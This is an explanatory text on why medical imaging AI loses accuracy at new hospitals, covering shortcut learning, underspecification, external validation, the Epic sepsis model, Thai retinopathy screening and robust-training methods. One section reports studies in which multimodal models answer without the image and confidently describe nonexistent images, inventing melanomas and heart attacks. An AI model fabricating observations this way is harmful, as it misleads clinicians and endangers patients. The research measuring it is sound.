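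Medical treatment creates such shortcuts. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung, by inserting a chest drain. Zech and colleagues point out that drains are common in NIH X-rays labelled "pneumothorax", so a model may learn to detect the drain, which is easier to see than a small pneumothorax.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes how one label can cover several groups of patients who look different on a scan, and how a good average can hide poor results in one of those groups. The paper reports differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important groups. For example, a model for pneumothorax did better on patients who already had a drain than on those who did not.

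Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax have a chest drain, and a model detects 76 of those 80 but only 10 of the other 20. Its sensitivity is 86%. In an emergency department, where nobody has a drain yet, it would be 50%. Patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, since a doctor has already found the pneumothorax in those with one. An external test at a hospital with the same share of drains would again give 86%. To see the weakness, testers would have to score patients with and without drains separately, which requires knowing that drains matter and recording who has one.

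### Equal test scores, different models

A model can also rely on a shortcut that gives it no advantage in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good internal test scores. Those models may behave very differently on other data.

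Suppose a model has two inputs, cloudiness in the lung (a) and a marker on the image (b), each 0 or 1, and its score is w₁a + w₂b. If a and b are equal in every training scan, the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give the same scores. At a hospital that does not use the marker, b is always 0, so a patient with a cloudy lung scores 2, 0 or 1 respectively. The training data give no reason to prefer the first set, which ignores the marker, so arbitrary details such as the random starting weights determine which set training produces.

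To look for this in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a model that differed only in such details. They confirmed that the copies had similar internal scores, then compared them on stress tests, which use data selected or altered to expose a weakness.

In one case, researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The models' AUCs varied significantly more on 287 photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the 3,712 standard test images. When the researchers examined two of the models more closely, they found that the two had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

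The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten models for classifying skin conditions had similar overall accuracy but varied more within some skin types. Sampling noise could explain this variation except in type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The type IV result, based on 798 images, had a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence given that four skin types were tested.

The clearest medical case used health records instead of images. Fifteen models predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using data on 703,782 patients. They scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of accuracy. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy fell by different amounts for different models. The changes also reversed some decisions, mostly for different patients in each model.

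In one example, 1,000 genetic models predicted eye pressure about equally well for British people. A model's rank on that test was only weakly correlated with its rank for people of other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

Picking the model with the best internal score is therefore a poor way to find one that will work elsewhere. An external test result also applies only to the trained version that was tested. If a company retrains its product on the same data, the new version can have the same internal score and still fail at a hospital where the old one worked.

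Developers often test for such weaknesses by changing the brightness or contrast of their images. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared these simple edits with a generative model that redraws a patient's X-ray as another scanner might have produced it. Across 18 pneumonia classifiers, the change in performance on the redrawn images correlated at 0.93 with the change on real images from the other scanner, compared with 0.30 for the best simple edit. For mammograms, the new method's correlation was 0.69, and it underestimated some losses in performance. The generative model was also trained on images from the target scanners, so a developer could not use it for a scanner with no available data.

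### Multimodal models that answer without the image

Multimodal language models that answer written questions about images can take a shortcut by relying on the wording of the question instead of the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that if the text alone predicts most answers, a model that ignores the image is penalized almost as little in training as one that uses it, and more data of the same kind cannot separate the two. Access to the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points across ten subject areas. The training data also contain no questions with missing images, so the models never learn to decline them.

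Several groups have tested this by removing the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used questions that pair a short case history with one or more images, taken from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* used Japan's radiology board examination, and *PathoJev* (2026) used eight sets of mostly pathology questions. In *One state, many questions* (2026), the recent OpenAI model gpt-6-sol answered breast pathology questions with plain grey images in place of the real ones.

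| Questions | Model | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM, image required | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Japanese radiology board | o3 | 72% | 67% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | PathoJev-27B | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Breast pathology | gpt-6-sol | about 58% | 46.0% |

A model can sometimes score well without the image for a legitimate reason, because a case history contains real evidence from which a doctor could often make a good guess. But such a score is a poor measure of how well the model reads images. The scores in the third row are harder to justify, because clinicians had selected those 175 questions for having no clues in the text. Random guessing would give 20%. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%.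 The model had apparently used familiar combinations of options, or had seen the questions in training.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, when six sets of questions were given without their images. They also trained a small language model that could not process images on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions it had not trained on, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because a model can score this well without seeing the X-rays, the benchmark cannot show that any model reads them better than a radiologist. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that the models never use images.

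Missing images are also a practical risk, because uploads fail. Asadi and colleagues asked models about images that did not exist, and the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's invented findings included many melanomas and heart attacks. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests that the images models fill in are usually abnormal because people tend to publish images that show something remarkable. In *Hearsay* (2026), a Claude model diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time when asked about a "skin mole" with no picture attached, but always refused when the question mentioned a "skin lesion" instead.

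Removing the image is an imperfect test because the result depends on what a model does without one. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 NEJM questions without the images, mainly because it often refused to answer, which is the safer behaviour. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the question and substituted another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should stay the same if the new patient also has the finding and change if they don't.

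Of five openly available multimodal models tested on yes-or-no questions, three clearly used the image, but only partly. These three changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the right answer had changed, and 22% to 26% when it had not. A fourth model changed its answers about equally often in both cases. The fifth, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question.

Ordinary accuracy did not show these differences. A language model that received only the text scored 55.3% over all 2,548 questions, higher than two of the multimodal models. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present and "yes" was always correct. On a separate set of 200 cases with equal numbers of each answer, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. These were open models, mostly much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact figures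 may not apply to those.

Further training can make a model rely more on such features. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for correct answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 57%. But after this training, giving the model the wrong images lowered its accuracy by 13 percentage points, compared with 25 before, which suggests that it relied less on the images. The test had only 100 questions per benchmark, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

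### When hospital and department are useful evidence

Radiologists also use context, and they are right to suspect pneumonia more readily in a patient from a ward with many cases, so it may seem odd to count the department as a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia were 0.70 on the wards (41.1% against 58.9%) and 0.49 in the emergency department, a ratio of about 1.4. If an X-ray gives no evidence either way, the correct probability is 41% for a ward patient and 33% for an emergency patient, so a model that ignored the department would be less accurate.

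This helps when a hospital ranks patients from different departments in one queue, as long as the departments continue to differ in risk. It does not change the order of patients within a department. Similarly, the pooled model of Zech and colleagues had no real advantage within either hospital.

A model that uses the hospital to predict disease becomes unreliable when the link between the two changes. The odds of pneumonia at Mount Sinai were about 43 times those at NIH. If a model learned to apply that factor to images resembling Mount Sinai's, and a third hospital's images happened to resemble them, a patient there whose correct probability is 1% would get about 30%. Some of the factor came from labelling, because Mount Sinai's labels counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The link can also change within a hospital. If Mount Sinai moved its emergency X-ray machines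 to the wards, a model that associated those machines with lower risk would underestimate the risk for ward patients.

Some features appear in medical images only because a doctor has already suspected or diagnosed the disease, so they can't help a model make the initial diagnosis. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they suspected. The ink was informative in the training data, but a model that helps decide which lesions are suspicious will see them before anyone has marked them. The chest drain has the same problem, because doctors insert it after diagnosing the condition it treats.

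Even accurate context can mislead a clinician who does not know the model has used it. Suppose the image alone justifies a 50% probability of pneumonia, and knowing the patient's ward raises it to 58%. A radiologist who thinks the 58% is based on the image alone, and then adjusts for the ward again, arrives at 66%.

A hospital can avoid this by keeping the two kinds of evidence separate. The model estimates the probability from the image, then staff or software adjust it for the department using the odds formula and a rate they can update. This works only if training has kept the model from inferring the department from the image. Removing the shortcut does not always reduce accuracy. A kidney injury model that D'Amour and colleagues trained without the time of day did just as well on the internal test.

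## How much performance is lost in practice

Deep-learning models for radiology usually score lower on external tests than on internal ones. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found 83 studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that reported both kinds of test. Of the 86 models in these studies, 70 (81%) scored lower on the external test. Ridley, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, breaks the results down by the size of the change.

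| Change in AUC from internal to external test | Models |
|---|---|
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 (24%) |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 (24%) |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 (47%) |
| Rose by 0.05 or more | 4 (5%) |

Chance cannot explain this pattern, because it would have raised about as many scores as it lowered. But the average loss may be exaggerated. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that publishing favors positive results. A model whose internal score was partly due to luck is therefore more likely to appear in print.

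Yu and colleagues found no feature of a study that predicted the loss in performance. The number of images or institutions in the development data made no significant difference, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. A higher external score was not always a good sign, since the largest rise came from a public set of breast ultrasound images that contained very clear examples. Only three of the studies collected any data prospectively, so the review mostly measures performance on stored images rather than in working clinics.

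A small fall in AUC can accompany a larger rise in missed disease. In the meta-analysis *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, the pooled AUC was 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones. Sensitivity was 89% in internal tests and 83% in external ones, so 11% and 17% of cancers were missed. The difference is uncertain because the internal and external results come from different sets of studies and their confidence intervals overlap.

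In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven types of network on each of four large public X-ray datasets, three American and one Spanish, and tested each network on all four. Performance fell substantially on the unfamiliar datasets. It fell most on two measures that depend on positive predictive value, and therefore on how common the disease is, so some of the drop may only reflect rarer disease. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample from two of the datasets also disagreed with many of the labels that software had extracted from reports.

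### Harder cases, wrong thresholds and lost discrimination

A model can score lower at a new hospital because the cases there are harder. Suppose it detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones at every hospital. If 80% of a hospital's ill patients have severe disease, the model's sensitivity there is 88%. If only 40% do, its sensitivity is 74%. Retraining may not help if mild disease barely shows on the scan, and radiologists would probably also miss more mild cases than severe ones.

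A wrong threshold, as at the two breast screening services described earlier, does not change the AUC. Staff can correct it by using local cases to choose a new one.

Lost discrimination means the model has become worse at ranking ill patients above healthy ones of the same kind, which no change of threshold can fix. Harder cases also lower the AUC, so testers can't tell the two causes apart from the AUC alone. They have to compare patients of similar severity at both sites.

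In a prospective observational study, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) followed one COVID-19 chest X-ray model from public data to live use in 12 Minnesota hospitals.

| Test data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | above 0.95 |
| The same 12-hospital system, July 2020 | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | 0.76 |
| Emory University | 0.72 |
| The same 12-hospital system, live use from November 2020 | 0.70 |

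Much of the first score probably came from the kind of shortcut that DeGrave and colleagues found, because the public X-rays with and without COVID-19 again came from different sources.

The AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.70 without a change of hospital, a larger drop than between Minnesota and either outside university. The live test covered only patients whose COVID-19 status was unknown or negative when they had the X-ray. The model did better on severe disease than on mild or moderate disease, so harder cases are a plausible cause of the drop. COVID-19 also became rarer, from 25% of the July images to 5% of those in early 2021, but that alone would not change the AUC. The model showed no sign of further decline over 19 weeks of use.

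### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a product that did worse than its maker reported is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records. The model, released in 2018 and adopted by hundreds of hospitals, calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. They used an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At that threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about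 one alert in eight was correct. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an alert is most useful.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of success. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by using signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after the doctor had acted. Singh said Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he said its analysis was not wrong.

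The result also varied between hospitals. Other external tests of the first model gave AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems, all of which had adjusted the model first. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

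| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

At every system, the second version beat the first, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also roughly matched or exceeded the AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found in its own tests. But every system had adjusted the model, so these results are not evidence that an unadjusted copy would do as well.

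The table shows both a threshold problem and a difference in discrimination. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, which a local threshold would fix. Even with a local threshold, Michigan's false alarm rate was nearly three times Emory's (17% against 6%). Part of this difference is probably because Michigan, like Oregon, contributed only specialist centres, where sepsis more often begins after admission and is harder to predict.

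The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

The alerts may also have looked more accurate than they were because they prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced, so this effect was probably small.

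In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, kept most of its accuracy in use but often gave no answer. An earlier test, reported in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, used 25,326 stored images from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade. The system detected 97% of cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for human graders. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders.

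Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. Before the clinics had it, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks. Answers typically took another one to two weeks. Beede and colleagues report that nurses could usually recognise an abnormal eye but did not know how to grade its severity. The AI could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

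To protect its accuracy, the software rejected images below a set quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Some nurses thought the rejected images showed healthy eyes and spent time retaking or editing them. The software also had to upload each image, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours because the internet was slow.

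*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a prospective study that ran alongside this fieldwork and analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retina specialists who checked every image. An earlier study on stored Thai images had found sensitivities of 95.0% and 90.1% for the same condition in two rounds of screening, so the system seems to have lost little accuracy in live use. However, the programme referred 31.5% of patients, some because of unreadable images or poor eyesight. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, so unnecessary referrals were a serious problem.

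The same system has since screened more than 600,000 people in India. Google staff and partners checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*). Sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%. The software graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so those patients were still referred. This is good evidence that accuracy held up over more than four years, though the result is somewhat flattering because the sample included only images on which three eye doctors agreed.

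The software rejected 20.9% of the images for poor quality, while the doctors found only 13.1% unreadable, so at least 351 of its 947 rejections were images that the doctors could grade. It rejected 33% of images from people over 60 and 15% from younger people. The 97% applies only to images the software accepted, so a clinic that planned its staffing around that number would underestimate how many patients still need a person to assess them.

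In October 2024, Google announced partnerships with three companies that aim to provide 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, once local regulators approve.

### New test images for old benchmarks

Research on everyday photographs gives a cleaner measure of the loss, because researchers can repeat the original data collection almost exactly. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs that developers use to compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and asked online workers whether each one showed a given object. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

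The newest models kept their lead on the new images, and improvements on the old images went with slightly larger ones on the new. If years of competition had tuned the models to the old test set, the newest should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they chose photographs that nearly all the workers had matched to the label, the loss disappeared. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that noise in the workers' answers had made the new set harder than intended. Correcting for this left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost unexplained. Even a careful copy of a test can therefore produce a loss that has little to do with the model.

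Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a regular relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. It appeared with everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras, and across many kinds of model. The relation is close to a straight line after a transformation called the probit, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64):

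probit(new accuracy) = a × probit(old accuracy) + b

For example, if a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on the old data would have 78% on the new data, and one with 95% would have 87%. If such a line held for a pair of hospitals, a buyer could predict a model's accuracy at the second hospital from its accuracy at the first, and the best model at one would also be the best at the other.

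Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data too, but some medical images are exceptions. On tissue slides from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals could differ widely in accuracy on slides from a new one. The relation was also weak for some artificial changes to images, such as added noise. It can even reverse. In an experiment by Zech and colleagues, the models with the highest internal scores had the lowest scores at Indiana. A hospital can't assume that the relation holds for its own data until it has tested several models on them.

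### An X-ray study in 26 countries

Some products have done well across many sites. The largest such study, *Performance of a complete AI radiographic suite across 258,373 X-rays* (2026), tested software from the French company AZmed on images from 100 centres in 26 countries, taken from January 2022 to April 2025. The part that detects fractures and other injuries had an AUC of 0.983, a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 96.4%. The part for chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.978, a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 87.9%. Performance did not drop significantly in any group by age, sex or country.

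These results suggest that a model need not fail when used outside the setting where it was developed. According to Business News This Week (2026), the researchers excluded no images for poor quality, and the software processed all of them without a technical failure. This differs markedly from what happened in the Thai clinics.

However, the study is not fully independent of the maker. Its senior author, Sean Raj, is a senior executive at SimonMed, a US imaging chain that has been an AZmed customer since 2023. SimonMed supplied the American images and had earlier provided data for one of AZmed's FDA applications.

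The reference standard matters more, because the study measures agreement with people who looked at the same images. Two readers labelled each X-ray, and a third, senior reader decided when they disagreed. If both readers missed a faint fracture, the X-ray counted as normal, so missing it did not lower the software's score. A CT scan or a later X-ray would have revealed some of those fractures. The test also used stored images. It shows high performance but does not measure a loss, because it had no internal score for comparison.

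A smaller prospective study tested AZmed's fracture software and two competing products on 1,037 adults, 29.6% of whom had fractures. Its researchers concluded, more cautiously, that the tools were not yet robust enough to diagnose on their own, according to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head*.

### Testing at every hospital

A good result at one outside hospital is weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next. The four AUCs for Epic's second model average 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.046. If the four health systems were a random sample and AUCs followed a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for a fifth would run from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. Each health system's own confidence interval extended only about 0.01 either way, because it reflects chance variation in which patients came, but not differences between hospitals. Estimating those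 differences requires more than one external site.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) add in *All models are local* that researchers often choose external datasets for their availability rather than their resemblance to the hospitals that will use the model. They argue that models that also use information about how care is organised should not be expected to work everywhere. For example, it would be suspicious if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai.

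One proposal is to replace external validation with recurring local validation. A hospital first runs the model on its own past cases. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording the outputs without showing them to clinicians, and compares them with the eventual diagnoses. Hiding the outputs also prevents the feedback that complicated the Epic study. Developers can use these cases to adjust the model before it goes live, and the hospital repeats the checks for as long as it uses the model.

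External validation can eliminate a poor model before dozens of hospitals spend money discovering the same weakness, so Youssef and colleagues seem to go too far in suggesting that it may not be necessary.

The main obstacle to local validation is the number of confirmed cases it needs. Sun and colleagues calculated that at 5% prevalence they needed 3,980 predictions for an adequate test. Their 12 hospitals produced 5,335 in 11 weeks. A hospital with a twelfth of those patients would need almost two years to reach 3,980, and it might replace its scanner before the test was finished.

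Repeated checks also include too few severe cases to measure sensitivity precisely. For Google's retinopathy system, three eye doctors grade each of about 400 images every quarter, a process that Brant and colleagues call costly. At the rate of severe disease in the Indian sample, 400 images would include about 13 severe cases. Even if the software caught all 13, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 75%. Hospitals can get more precise results by pooling their cases, but a pooled average can hide a failure at one hospital.

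## Training methods meant to hold up on new data

Developers have tried many ways to make models lose less accuracy at new hospitals. Some methods change the training images or the quantity that training minimises, and others adapt the finished model to the hospital that will use it. The standard baseline is ordinary training on pooled data, which has been hard to beat.

### Ordinary training and augmentation

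In ordinary training, developers pool the labelled scans from all available hospitals and search for the weights with the lowest average penalty. If ℓ is the penalty on one scan, f is the model and N is the number of scans, the objective is:

minimise (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every scan counts equally, whichever hospital it came from, so a hospital that supplies 80% of the scans has 80% of the weight in the average.

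Augmentation keeps this objective but alters the images. Each time a scan is used in training, the computer randomly changes its brightness, colour or sharpness and keeps the label the same. Brightness then no longer predicts the label, so the model gains nothing by relying on it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as a way of removing features. Augmentation helps if the random changes resemble the real differences between hospitals. It can do harm if they hide a sign of disease or injury, for example if blurring erases a hairline fracture but the scan is still labelled "fracture".

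Some of the best evidence for augmentation comes from Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from five hospitals, on which models decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. Laboratories stain tissue differently, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows that one hospital's patches are much more purple than another's. In *MorphGen* (2025), models trained on one hospital at a time scored 62.4% on average with ordinary training and 85.5% with augmentation. For one of the five hospitals, the score rose from 53.8% to 91.3%.

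Results depend on the choice of changes. RandStainNA, which varies the staining, scored only 63.6% in the same comparison. However, *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) found that simple stain augmentation improved results considerably on a different pathology task.

Augmentation can also work well for segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or lesion. Researchers usually score outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of their areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) trained models on images with randomly altered textures. In one comparison, the Dice score was 1.5 percentage points below that of a model trained on the new site's own data. The gap was larger in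 two of 16 pairs of training and test data, and reached 12 points in one of them.

### Average loss and worst-group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes the objective. It minimises the average penalty at whichever hospital has the highest one:

minimise max(L_A, L_B, …)

Here L_A is the average penalty, or loss, at hospital A. Suppose hospital A supplies 800 scans, hospital B supplies 200, and developers can choose between two models.

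| | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average over all scans | Worst hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Model 1 is better by the standard of ordinary training because its average loss is lower, but Model 2 is better by the standard of Group DRO because its loss at the worst hospital is 0.35, compared with 0.60 for Model 1.

The better model for a third hospital depends on its patients and scanners. If a share s of its scans resembles B's and the rest resemble A's, model 1 has a loss of 0.20 + 0.40s and model 2 a loss of 0.30 + 0.05s. Model 2 is better once s exceeds about 29%. If the scans resemble neither A's nor B's, the table gives no reason to prefer either model.

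In practice, the computer gives each hospital a weight. After each batch of scans, it multiplies each weight by exp(η × that hospital's loss), where η is a small number such as 0.01, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the losses stayed at 0.20 for A and 0.60 for B, equal starting weights would become 12% for A and 88% for B after 500 batches. The model would then learn mostly from B's scans until its loss there fell.

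*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) explains why group DRO can fail in large networks. A network that has memorised its training scans has almost no loss on any group, so training has no worst group left to improve, even though one group may still do badly on new cases. Limiting the size of the weights or stopping training early raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. Group DRO can also waste training on B if B's loss is high because its labels are unreliable, since no model can predict those labels well.

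### Invariance penalties and causal methods

Another family of methods adds a penalty for differences between hospitals:

minimise average loss + λ × difference between hospitals

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which differs between methods. CORAL compares the averages and covariances of the features that the network computes from each hospital's images. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) checks whether the same final step, from features to diagnosis, is best at every hospital.

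CORAL can remove real signs of disease from a model's features when prevalence differs between hospitals. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a feature equal to 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for everyone else would average 0.342 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, matching the pneumonia rates there. CORAL would penalise that difference. IRM would not, because the feature has the same relationship to pneumonia at both hospitals. Neither penalty would discourage a model from using chest drains to detect a pneumothorax if drains predict it equally well at every training hospital.

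Causal methods start from an assumption about how the data arose. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a measurement depends on both a disease and a background factor, such as age. Suppose 90% of the ill patients in the training data are old and 90% of the healthy ones are young. A rule that uses only age is wrong 10% of the time on this data, but 90% of the time at a hospital with the opposite pattern. Subtracting the effect of age from the measurement gives a rule that is wrong 2.3% of the time in both settings. This requires knowing how age affects the measurement, which methods usually have to estimate in practice.

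Counterfactual image generation is a related approach. The generative models described earlier, which test classifiers by redrawing X-rays as if they came from another scanner, can also supply training images. This is in effect augmentation with learned changes instead of hand-picked ones. But the generator may change more than the scanner's effect on the image. If most of the patients on one scanner were ill, the generator could add signs of disease whenever it imitates that scanner.

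Abdelsamea and colleagues reviewed more than 82 studies of causal methods in medical imaging. Most evaluated their methods with measures such as accuracy and AUC, which do not directly show whether a model has found real causes. Abdelsamea and colleagues also warn that forcing a model to behave identically everywhere can suppress differences between patient groups that matter for diagnosis.

### Whether these methods beat ordinary training

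In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight other methods on seven collections of images, mostly photographs and drawings. Each collection was divided into domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and they trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. Every method used the same network, the same data augmentation where appropriate, and the same number of attempts at finding good settings. The benchmark, called DomainBed, required training 45,900 networks.

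No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point in average accuracy. Many earlier papers reported larger gains, but they often used smaller networks or weaker versions of ordinary training as a baseline. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes those gains largely to inconsistent evaluation.

DomainBed contains no medical images, but *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested similar methods on ten datasets from real applications, including Camelyon17, a set of slides from several hospitals. A model with ordinary training was 93.2% accurate on slides from its training hospitals and 70.3% accurate on slides from a new hospital. The other methods did no better at the new hospital.

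| Method | DomainBed average | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 59.5% |

The Camelyon17 results had standard deviations of 6 to 8 points across repeated runs, so the ranking of methods is uncertain. Group DRO did help classify online comments, raising accuracy on the worst-performing demographic group from 56% to 70%. That group was already in the training data, though, so the task was easier than generalizing to a new hospital.

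The results were disappointing partly because developers must choose settings, such as λ, without seeing the new data. In one DomainBed collection, the link between a digit's colour and its label varied between domains. When the researchers chose settings using the training domains, IRM and ordinary training both scored about 52%. When they used the test domain instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could avoid the colour shortcut, but finding the right settings required data that a developer would not normally have.

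Some recent medical studies report clearer gains. Bai and colleagues trained a model so that, within each age and sex group, its errors did not depend on the hospital. On chest X-rays from three sources, the AUC rose from 0.801 with ordinary training to 0.842. On a version of Camelyon17 with an artificial link between hospital and patient group, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 93.2% overall and from 55.2% to 70.5% in the worst group. But a control version with randomised information reached 66.9% in the worst group, so about three quarters of the worst-group gain did not depend on the causal information the method is supposed to use.

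Zhu and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, training on one American database and testing on another, and also the reverse. Their causal method raised the AUC by 0.036 in one direction and 0.035 in the other. They describe these results as exploratory.

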